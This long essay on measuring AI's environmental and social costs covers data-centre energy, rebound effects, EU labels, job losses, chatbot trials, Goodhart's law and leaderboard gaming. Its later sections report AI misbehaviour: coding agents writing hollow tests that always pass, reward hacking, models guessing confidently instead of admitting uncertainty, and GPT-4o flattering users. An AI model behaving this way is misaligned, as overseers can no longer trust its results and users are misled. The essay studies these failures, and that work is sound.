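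Their first question seems the most useful, because a company can answer it with one additional number. A rising total shows that efficiency gains were not enough to reduce the burden on the grid, though not that they were worthless, since the same work would have used more energy without them. Gujral and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who wants to build more data centres should have to prove that this will reduce the total burden. Whether that requirement is justified depends on how much the extra computing is worth, which can't be determined from energy figures.

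Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) report in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* that the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew by 550 per cent between 2010 and 2018, while efficiency gains kept the rise in their electricity use to only about 6 per cent. They doubt that this will happen again. People can watch only so many hours of video, but a reasoning model can keep improving its answers with more computing, so its developer has a reason to use any saving for longer reasoning. Cooling also offers little further saving, because the power usage effectiveness (PUE) of the largest data centres, which is their total energy use divided by the energy used by their computing equipment, has levelled off at around 1.1.

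The argument about cooling is strong, since eliminating all the overhead of a data centre with a power usage effectiveness of 1.1 would save only 9 per cent of its electricity. The argument about demand is less certain. Even if more computing always improves an answer, customers won't always pay for the improvement. Wiesner and colleagues give reasons to expect growth and cite huge construction plans, but they don't measure how demand responds to lower costs.

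### Could AI save energy elsewhere?

A data centre's electricity could be worth using if AI cut fuel use in lorries, factories and offices by more. The rebound effect applies there too. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, write the change in a sector's energy use, if it fully adopts AI, as

ΔE = E × [(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1],

where E is the energy used in work that AI could affect, η is the share of energy saved per unit of output, and ε is the growth in output that follows. Energy use falls only if ε is below η ÷ (1 − η). If AI cuts the fuel for each delivery by 20 per cent, total fuel use falls as long as deliveries grow by less than 25 per cent.

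He and colleagues applied this to the United States. In commercial buildings, they estimate a saving equivalent to about 65 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours) a year, because cheaper heating or scheduling doesn't make companies want much more office space. But they estimate increases of about 365 TWh in industry and 330 in transport, where lower costs lead to more production and more journeys. The net result is an increase of about 630 TWh, several times the 176 TWh of electricity that American data centres used in 2023. (The larger figure includes gas and other fuels, so the two are not directly comparable.)

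This supports the claim that rebound depends on demand, but not the hope that AI will save energy overall. The size of the increase is very uncertain. The middle 90 per cent of the simulations range from about 150 to 1,200 TWh. The rebound rates come from older technologies, such as ride-hailing, because nobody has yet measured them for AI in these sectors. The model also excludes wholly new products and services.

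In *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*, Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 523 studies of AI's environmental effects and found that 82 per cent reported mainly positive ones. Most of the studies examined particular applications, often ones designed to save energy, such as smart electricity grids. Only 11 per cent considered wider effects such as rebound, and just over half of those reported positive effects. Fewer than 5 per cent of the 523 studies considered water.

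### Totals for all data centres

Estimates of total electricity use avoid the problem of choosing a typical prompt, but they cover all data centres, including those that store email and stream films. A United Nations University report from June 2026 put the total for 2025 at 448 TWh. *UN chief urges AI firms to 'come clean' over environmental footprint* (Wright, 2026) says that only ten countries used more. The European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) gives 415 TWh a year, about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and a projection of 945 TWh for 2030.

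Ordinary chatbot prompts account for very little of this. Jegham and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would answer about 772 billion prompts in 2025 and use 0.39 to 0.46 TWh, or about 0.1 per cent of the UN University's total. That is as much electricity as 35,000 American homes use, but too little to explain why companies are building so many data centres. Training, longer tasks, video and computing unrelated to AI must make up most of the rest, but the published totals don't show how much each contributes.

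### What the UN and EU ask for

In June 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative. It calls on large AI companies to disclose their carbon, water and land footprints and to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030 (UN University, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative*, 2026). Renewables now supply about 27 per cent of data centres' electricity and coal about 30 per cent (St. John, *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy*, 2026).

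The initiative aims to make companies' figures comparable, but the announcement includes no legal duty or method of measurement. It doesn't specify whether a company should use market-based or location-based accounting, or whether its water figure should include water used in power generation. Two companies could therefore do as Guterres asks and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

The European Union's proposal is more specific, but it rates data centres rather than AI models. The European Commission published it on September 21, 2026. It would cover data centres with more than 500 kilowatts of computing capacity, and the first labels are due in 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments had two months to examine the proposal first. The labels would draw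 on reports that larger data centres must already submit to an EU database every year, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). That could be a problem because only about a third of operators had submitted complete data, according to Digital Watch's undated *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*.

The label grades energy and water efficiency from A to G, and also covers factors such as waste heat reuse. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), bases the energy grade on PUE, with an A for data centres at 1.15 or below and a B for those up to 1.25. The Commission revised the draft in July, so the final thresholds may differ.

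A data centre's PUE can get worse when it uses less electricity. Suppose a data centre uses 100 gigawatt-hours a year for its computers and 15 for overheads, which gives it a PUE of 1.15 and an A grade. The operator then installs computers that do the same work with half the electricity, and the overheads fall from 15 to 10. The data centre now uses 60 gigawatt-hours a year instead of 115, but its PUE has risen to 1.20 and its grade has dropped to a B.

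The scheme's July draft had two indicators for renewable energy certificates, but only one required the clean power to match the timing of the data centre's use, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres*. Mereu (2026) criticises the published version on similar grounds in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*. The Commission is separately consulting on minimum performance standards until December 14 and plans to propose a law in the second quarter of 2027.

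### What a developer can know before release

Some of these numbers exist before anyone outside the company uses a model, and others depend on what people do with it.

| Number | What a developer can know before release |
|---|---|
| Energy used in training | The actual figure, if the company metered it |
| Energy for a set of test tasks | The actual figure, on the planned hardware |
| PUE, cooling water and grid emissions | Last year's averages for the planned data centres |
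| Energy for the median or average real prompt | A forecast, because it depends on what people ask and how busy the machines are |
| Training energy per prompt | A forecast, because it depends on how many prompts the model will answer |
| Total energy use and rebound | A range of scenarios |

A developer could improve the fourth of these by replaying past conversations through the new model, as OpenAI did to forecast misbehaviour, and measuring the energy the machines use. This would underestimate energy use if people gave the new model longer tasks, so the developer should also test some long agent tasks and report those results separately.

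The total is harder to forecast, but a developer can state its assumptions. If it expects an average of 0.3 Wh per prompt and 2 billion prompts a day, it is forecasting about 220 gigawatt-hours a year. If metered use is later found to be 400 gigawatt-hours, the company can check whether people sent more prompts than it expected or each prompt used more energy. More efficient software might reduce the energy used per prompt, but it could also further increase the number of prompts if their growth is a rebound effect.

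## Why are social costs so hard to measure?

Social costs are the external costs that affect people's work, relationships and communities. A company can meter the electricity a model uses, but it has no similar instrument for counting the people who failed to get a job or became lonelier because of the model. Five obstacles make social costs hard to measure, and most social costs involve several of them.

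### Small, late and disputed costs

Many social costs are small for each person who bears them. Suppose driverless taxis delay each of a city's 2 million daily bus passengers by 20 seconds. Hardly anyone would notice, but the delays would add up to about 11,000 hours a day. A city with good bus records could detect a 20-second change in the average journey, but it would be much harder to show that the taxis caused it rather than roadworks.

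Other social costs take years to appear. An accountancy firm that gives its routine work to AI can save money immediately by hiring fewer trainees, but may be short of experienced accountants ten years later. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, looks for early signs of this. According to a summary by Irwin and Brown (2026), *1m+ missing jobs*, the entry-level share of job postings in industries that use AI widely was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, it hardly changed. This share is a leading metric, and it will take years to find out how well it predicts a shortage of experienced staff.

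The size of a cost can also depend on how people adapt. McKinsey's *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million American workers in shrinking occupations may have to change jobs, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly companies automate and how that affects the demand for labour. Even an exact number wouldn't give the cost, because a clerk who finds better-paid work within a month loses far less than one who is unemployed for two years. The report also estimates that only about one in seven of these workers could change jobs with little or no retraining, and that about 85 per cent of growing jobs require a credential. The cost therefore depends partly on the price of a nursing course and on whether a 50-year-old clerk is willing to take it, which no test of an AI system can measure. Some of the gains are hard to count too,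 since standard labour data can be poor at capturing the jobs that new technologies create, according to Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs*.

Sometimes people disagree about whether an effect is a cost at all. If a man going through a divorce talks to a chatbot every evening, one psychologist may see support he couldn't otherwise get, and another a substitute for friends. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues describe both views in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*. Counting the minutes he spends talking wouldn't settle their disagreement, because both psychologists would accept the count.

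Job losses cause a similar disagreement. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, who argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments to people whose jobs disappear. Sperling presumably disagrees with anyone who thinks the only harm in losing a job is the lost income, which a large enough payment would cancel.

### The missing office jobs

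To count the jobs that AI has removed, researchers have to estimate how many there would have been without it. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US used the growth in white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 as their baseline. If that growth had continued, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has about 31.9 million, or 1.5 million fewer. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

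Other baselines produce very different numbers. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives figures for two of them.

| Baseline | White-collar jobs missing |
|---|---|
| The number in April 2023 | 0.7 million |
| The 2005–19 growth path | 1.5 million |
| Growth since November 2022 as fast as in the rest of the private sector | About 2 million |
| The number in April 2023, plus the average yearly growth of 2010–19 | About 2.7 million |

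The last two rows are rough because they combine figures published in February and November. The fourth baseline gives a larger gap than the second partly because its growth rate leaves out the 2008 financial crisis. The first and fourth baselines start from April 2023, just after companies finished a burst of pandemic hiring, so their starting number may be unusually high.

None of these figures is an estimate of AI's effect. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this caution, since Axios reports that employment in the main white-collar sectors peaked in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, so chatbots can't have started the decline. The sectors' output has continued to grow with fewer workers, which could be because AI is doing some of the work or because companies had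 hired more people than they needed.

The figures on entry-level postings are somewhat better evidence, because they compare industries that use a lot of AI with the whole economy, and interest rates rose for everyone. But the industries that use the most AI may also have overhired the most. AI's true effect could be close to zero, or could exceed 1.5 million jobs if white-collar employment would otherwise have grown faster than it used to.

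### What developers report

Some social costs are much easier to find out because the developer already has the records. For example, it knows what it pays the people who label its training data, or can ask its contractors. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of this information becomes public.

The researchers collected 186 reports that developers had published when releasing a model, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers writing about their own models, and 20 were mixed. The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on each of seven kinds of impact. A 0 meant the source contained nothing on the subject, a 1 meant a vague mention, a 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the evaluation properly. They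 also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers.

| Kind of impact | Release reports that covered it | Third-party results (each model counted separately) |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
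| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 8% | 0 |

Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06 per cent) covered labour conditions. Third parties published nothing on the subject, presumably because they can't see a developer's contracts. The figure for environmental costs overstates how much developers reported, because a developer could score a 1 just by naming the chips it had used.

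The average score was 0.77 for developers and 2.64 for third parties, but this comparison exaggerates the difference because an omitted impact counts as a 0 only for developers. A developer that earned a 3 on two of the seven impacts and omitted the rest would average 0.86, while an outside researcher who studied only bias and earned a 3 would average 3. The scores also measure the detail of the reporting rather than the quality of the evaluation, so a badly designed test could earn a 3 if it was fully described, and an excellent test would earn a 0 if the company kept it secret.

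Reuel and colleagues found that developers' coverage of environmental costs and bias had declined. The average environmental score fell from 2.0 for the five models released in the second quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. The evidence for a decline in bias coverage is mixed. Meta described its bias tests in detail for several early models but only vaguely for its most recent one, and Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. Yet the average bias score for all developers in the last quarter studied was 1.09, the highest since early 2023.

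The interviews suggest several reasons for the gaps. One employee of a commercial developer said that evaluations run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us", and that the company was playing down bias because of the political climate. Another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies stay silent to avoid looking bad. Toxic content gets more attention because it can embarrass a company's customers. Interviewees also mentioned too few staff, a lack of good tests, and data centre operators that won't reveal where their machines are, which makes it hard to work out emissions. Only ten people were interviewed, few of them from outside Europe and North America, so they can't represent the whole industry.

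Reuel and colleagues distinguish between impacts that developers don't know how to measure and impacts that they choose not to report. They say developers choose not to report environmental costs, since they used to report them, but don't know how to measure labour conditions. The second judgement seems too generous to developers, who could publish how many labellers they used, in which countries and at what pay without a new method. Reuel and colleagues themselves list three existing sets of guidelines for this kind of work.

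The study left out effects on society, such as inequality, because they depend on how people use a model. Even if a model scored perfectly on all seven impacts, we would know little about its effect on unemployment or loneliness.

### Judging AI by human well-being

IEEE, an international engineering association that publishes technical standards, has tried to cover those wider effects. Its standard IEEE 7010-2020 describes how an organisation can assess what an AI product does to human well-being. It is a "recommended practice", so it tells organisations what they should do rather than what they must do. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who were members of the group that developed it, explain its five activities. A driverless taxi operator might carry them out as follows:

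1. **Analysis and consultation.** The operator lists everyone the service could affect, including people who will never ride in its cars. It then interviews passengers, private hire drivers and people who live near its depots about the benefits and harms they expect.
2. **Choosing indicators.** The operator chooses measures from twelve domains: everyday feelings, community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, mental well-being, satisfaction with life, and work. Most should come from established surveys. For private hire drivers, it might choose weekly earnings and a standard question about life satisfaction. It records where each indicator came from, why it chose it and whether it changed the wording.
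3. **Collecting data.** Before the service opens, the operator surveys the people it expects to affect and a similar group that it doesn't. It repeats the surveys after the opening.
4. **Analysis and improvement.** The operator compares the two groups over time, looks for effects it didn't expect and changes the service if necessary.
5. **Repetition.** It goes through the process again with better indicators.

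On the day of release, the operator would therefore have a baseline and a list of possible harms, but no measured effect on well-being. Checking indicators in all twelve domains also makes a false alarm likely, as checking twenty measures of a taxi fleet did. The operator should therefore name the most important indicators beforehand. The surveys can be intrusive too, since they may ask people about their health, income and feelings.

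There is little public evidence that anyone has used the standard. Schiff and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no case studies existed yet, and offered hypothetical ones about self-driving cars and healthcare robots. IEEE (2020) still lists the standard as active and provides it free, but its working group has no current projects. A follow-up group, described in IEEE's *Global Artificial Intelligence Systems (AIS) Flourishing Initiative*, proposes guides and workshops but doesn't name an organisation that has applied the standard. Companies may have used it privately, but outsiders can't tell whether it led to better decisions.

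### Finding the cause

Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the standard's comparison between similar groups may not show what caused a change. Drivers who work near the new taxis may differ from other drivers in ways the operator didn't measure. Three methods can help.

In a *randomised trial*, the people who get the system are chosen at random. If the groups with and without it are large enough, they will be alike in almost every other way, so the system probably caused any later difference between them. A developer can run such a trial before wide release.

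In a *staggered launch*, everyone gets the system eventually, but some places get it earlier. Suppose driverless taxis start in ten London boroughs in January and another ten in July, with the boroughs assigned to each group at random. By June, bus journeys have become two minutes longer in the first group and one minute longer in the second. Roadworks and weather probably affected both groups about equally, so the estimated effect of the taxis is one extra minute per journey. The comparison gets much harder in July, when both groups have taxis. It also assumes that the taxis stay in their own boroughs, because taxis that slowed buses in the other group would make the effect look smaller.

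In a *panel survey*, the same people answer the same questions several times, which can reveal losses that an average hides. If 100 of 1,000 drivers lose half their income and the other 900 each earn about 6 per cent more, average earnings hardly change, but a panel shows who lost. A survey of a new sample of working drivers each year would miss anyone who had left the trade. A panel can miss them too if they stop answering, so the organisers must try to keep in touch. A panel alone doesn't establish the cause of a loss, but a city could combine it with a staggered launch.

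### A trial of 981 chatbot users

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial of social effects in 981 people, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text or voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. At the start and end of the trial, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

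The type of chatbot and the type of conversation had no significant effect on these outcomes. But people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever version they had. An early version of the paper warned that long daily use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes", and the press reported the warning widely.

Ophir and colleagues object that the trial didn't randomise how long people used the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it. The MIT Media Lab, where many of the researchers work, also acknowledges that the design can't establish cause for factors like usage time. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of the problem but doesn't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to the chatbot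 more.

The average participant used the chatbot for only 5.3 minutes a day, and Ophir and colleagues doubt that so little use could do much harm. They prefer to emphasise that participants were, on average, less lonely at the end of the trial. But that finding is no stronger as evidence of cause, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, and without a comparison group we can't tell whether people would have become less lonely anyway. Ophir and colleagues recommend that future trials randomise the amount of use, which would address the main dispute. A developer could do this by giving a random half of volunteers a daily time limit.

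Ophir and colleagues also say that the absence of clear harm is not evidence of safety, because dependence may take longer than four weeks to develop. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. If a chatbot made one user in a thousand seriously isolated, it would affect 500,000 people among 500 million users. A trial of 981 people would be expected to include about one such person, and nobody could tell whether the chatbot or something else had caused that person's isolation.

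### When everyone uses it

Even a much larger and longer trial of individuals could be misleading about an AI's effect on society, because people affect one another. Suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and a trial gives half of them an AI that improves their applications. Seven of the 50 with the AI get a job, and three of the 50 without it. Judging by the trial, the AI raises an applicant's chance from 6 to 14 per cent. But if all 100 applicants have it, there are still only ten jobs, so each applicant's chance is 10 per cent, the same as before the AI existed. The AI's users gained only by taking jobs that the others would have got. Employers might also stop trusting written applications and hold more interviews, which would take up everyone's time.

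Trials of chatbots could have the opposite problem and miss a cost to people outside the trial. A man who talks to a chatbot instead of phoning his sister may feel no lonelier, but his sister may feel lonelier, and the researchers won't have surveyed her. Habits can also change once most people have a product. A teenager whose friends all spend their evenings with chatbots has fewer people to go out with, whether or not the teenager uses one.

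Researchers can measure some social costs by randomly choosing which schools or towns get an AI system and surveying everyone in them, including people who never use it. For example, thirty schools could adopt a chatbot in September and thirty more the following year. This works for friendships, which are mostly local, but less well for jobs, because a company in a town with the AI can take customers from a company in a town without it. The second town then no longer shows what would have happened without the AI.

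## Why does what is measured shape what gets built?

A chatbot developer usually knows how its newest model scores in mathematics and coding, but seldom knows whether the model makes people lonelier. Engineers deciding what to improve next tend to work on raising those scores. Metrics therefore influence what companies build as well as how they judge it. A metric can also stop measuring what it used to once people start optimizing for it.

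Central banks in several countries once tried to control inflation by targeting monetary quantities that had a stable relationship with it. In most cases the relationship broke down once the quantity became a target, according to Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have had the idea first, as Manheim (2023) notes in *Building less-flawed metrics*. Campbell was more concerned with how people behave. He argued that the more a society uses a number to make decisions, the more people corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the work it was meant to monitor. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be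 a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Goodhart's law concerns proxies that work until people make them targets. The hospital software that used spending as a proxy for illness had a different problem, because its proxy was wrong before anyone tried to influence it. Thomas and Uminsky think AI is especially exposed to Goodhart's law because training a model means adjusting it to improve some number, which makes that number a target from the start.

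### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

*Regressional* failure comes from luck and affects every inexact metric. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G is the goal. Selecting for a high M therefore favors lucky systems as well as good ones. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the test adds noise with the same standard deviation. If the top version scores 6 points above the mean, its true quality is on average only 3 points above the mean. It is still the right version to pick, but it will probably be worse than its score suggests.

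*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the distribution of a metric's large errors determines whether pushing the metric too far is merely useless or does harm. Suppose a grading program is usually within a point or two of the right mark, but a bug gives 1,000 points to any answer containing a certain odd phrase. A developer who picks the highest-scoring of ten answers will probably never see the bug, but one who picks from ten million will almost certainly choose an answer that triggers it. If such answers are worse than average, the developer would have done better by picking at random.

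*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. For example, careful programmers tend to have high test coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) points out that a coding agent told to maximise coverage may write tests that run every line, check nothing and always pass. The paper also classifies 2,243 agent runs as extremal failures, because in them the agent satisfied an automatic checker with a hollow program.

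*Causal* failure happens when changing the metric has no effect on the goal. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers take more words. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers the case where a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) learns this pattern. Training would then make answers longer without making them more informative.

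*Adversarial* failure requires someone else with different aims. For example, sellers buy fake reviews to rank higher in search results. Thomas and Uminsky also describe former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot's analysis of 84,695 YouTube videos from one week in April 2019. A video from the Russian state broadcaster RT had only about 55,000 views, but YouTube recommended it from an extraordinary number of channels. Chaslot inferred that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm, though the count alone can't prove that. The AI system can also be the adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its own models too weak to manipulate their scoring, but warned that later models might be able to. The hollow programs could arguably count as adversarial failures too, if the agents knew what the checker looked for.

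### Work that nobody scores

Even a perfectly accurate metric can do damage by drawing effort away from everything it doesn't measure. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991).

Suppose a team at an AI company will work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and divide the time as the company asks. One of its tasks is to raise a model's benchmark score, which the company can measure. The other is to look for dangerous behaviour that no existing test covers, and the company can't measure how well the team does that. Let the value of each task be 10 times the square root of the hours spent on it, so that the first few hours matter most. An equal split is worth

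10√20 + 10√20 ≈ 89.

The company then offers a bonus for each point on the benchmark. The team works 50 hours, all on the benchmark, because an hour on the other task earns no bonus. Its work is now worth 10√50 ≈ 71, a fifth less than before, even though it works a quarter more hours. The company can see only the benchmark score, which has gone up.

Holmström and Milgrom advise using bonuses sparingly when an important part of a job is hard to measure, even if the rest is easy. A fixed salary may work better, or the company can give the easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. This assumes that the tasks compete for the same hours and that the team doesn't mind which it does. If looking for dangerous behaviour also turned up faults that lowered the benchmark score, a bonus for raising the score would encourage that search too.

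Manheim makes the same point about schools. If a school's rating is half reading and half arithmetic, then science, art and physical education count for nothing. Even a rough measure of art would relieve some of the pressure to cancel art classes.

### Features left out of the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove something stronger about a machine that follows an incomplete goal. Their model makes four main assumptions:

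- People value several features of the world, and always prefer more of each.
- The features draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The machine's goal includes some of the features and omits at least one.
- The machine pushes its goal as far as it will go, and cares about nothing else.

If the process reaches a stable state, every feature omitted from the machine's goal ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature in its goal, so the state would not be stable.

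Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends posts. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of posts and community well-being, and adds the four together. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and engagement quality can be measured, so the designer puts only those two in the goal. The figures below use a made-up starting point and a minimum of zero for each feature.

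| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Diversity | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Community well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The system's goal (first two) | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| What the designer values (all four) | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The system does real good at first. By the middle column it has reached the best possible total, but the value of its goal keeps rising after that, so a designer who watched only the goal would have no reason to stop it.

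The loss in this example is modest because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit under two further conditions. An omitted feature must be able to fall far enough, and going too far in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the second condition, since the more revenue a system already earns, the more of something else it has to give up for each further gain.

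They offer two remedies. The first is to make the system leave the omitted features as they are, so that any improvement in its goal is real. In the example, diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units of attention (49 + 49), so revenue and engagement quality could not rise. The total would stay at 16, which is safe but no improvement. The methods for penalising side effects are attempts at this remedy.

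The second remedy is for the designer to revise the goal repeatedly, each time including the features that would add the most value for the resources they use. This works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly between revisions and doesn't obstruct the revisions.

Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. The designer tells the system to trade off only the features with the highest and lowest marginal value, leaving the others unchanged. Here it might first trade diversity for revenue until both reach 5, which raises the total to 18. Trading well-being for engagement quality then raises the total to 20, the maximum. But the designer has to know at each step how much a little more community well-being would be worth, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call well-being extremely hard to measure.

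A goal can include every feature and still fail if it gives one of them slightly the wrong value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers goals that reward a step on the way to the real aim. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery but then needs 1,000 minutes to return and recharge, so it averages about 0.1 points a minute. If the designer also gives it 1 point for each minute at the depot, because it has to go there to collect parcels, the robot will score highest by never leaving.

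Both formal results describe what happens when people or machines pursue a goal single-mindedly. Reputation, conscience and legal risk restrain real developers, so the results don't show how much damage metrics do in practice.

### Scores that reward guessing

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of scoring tests helps hallucination persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A model that is only 5 per cent sure of an answer will therefore score higher on average by guessing than by saying it doesn't know.

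Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, would put a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost t ÷ (1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

points for giving it. This is more than zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The term pt appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves p > t. Answering therefore pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, 0.75 makes it cost 3, and 0.9 makes it cost 9. With a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, as in most tests now.

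Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B guesses at those 40 and gets a quarter of them right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 70 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 60 | −20 |

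Model B gets a higher ordinary score than Model A, although it has no information that Model A lacks. A company choosing by that score would release Model B, which makes things up.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details. They propose changing the main tests, because they doubt that new tests of hallucination will help much while the main ones keep rewarding guesses. They also want each test to state how confident a model should be before it answers. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer and one that usually guesses would each score better under different hidden penalties for errors, and developers would argue about which penalty was fair.

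The scoring argument is hard to fault mathematically, but it explains why hallucination persists rather than where it starts. Kalai and colleagues trace its origin to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that evaluations don't directly cause the problem. *Nature* published a later version of the research in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). A survey of ten scoring rules doesn't show how much less models would make up if the rules changed. Still, developers do seem to get the behaviour they reward. For example, a training signal based on thumbs-up ratings probably helped make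 GPT-4o flatter users.

### Twenty-seven tries at a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena became the best-known public ranking of language models. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method then turns millions of votes into a score for each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that the Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the Arena leading up to its Llama 4 release, Google had 10 between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

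To test how much scores vary by chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone could explain the gap. A developer who could publish only the higher score would rise several places without having a better model.

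Testing more versions tends to raise the best score through luck alone. If the margins of error are the usual 95 per cent ones, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points above its true level on average. Meta's versions presumably differed, so some of any gain would have been real, and picking the best of several candidates is a sensible way to develop a product. The problem is comparing the best of 27 scores with another company's only score. The Arena also didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one the public could use.

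The companies with the most models on the Arena also collected the most data on what its visitors ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test resembling the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. This is fairly direct evidence that a developer can improve at the Arena without improving much at anything else.

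Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena, and they began the study after wondering why their own model appeared so rarely. That is a reason to treat their findings with care, though the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They recommend that the Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

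### Clicks, comments and anger

On social media, the metric determines what billions of people see. Thomas and Uminsky write that Google treated more time spent watching YouTube as a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. Chaslot says this favoured conspiracy theories, because people who believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching.

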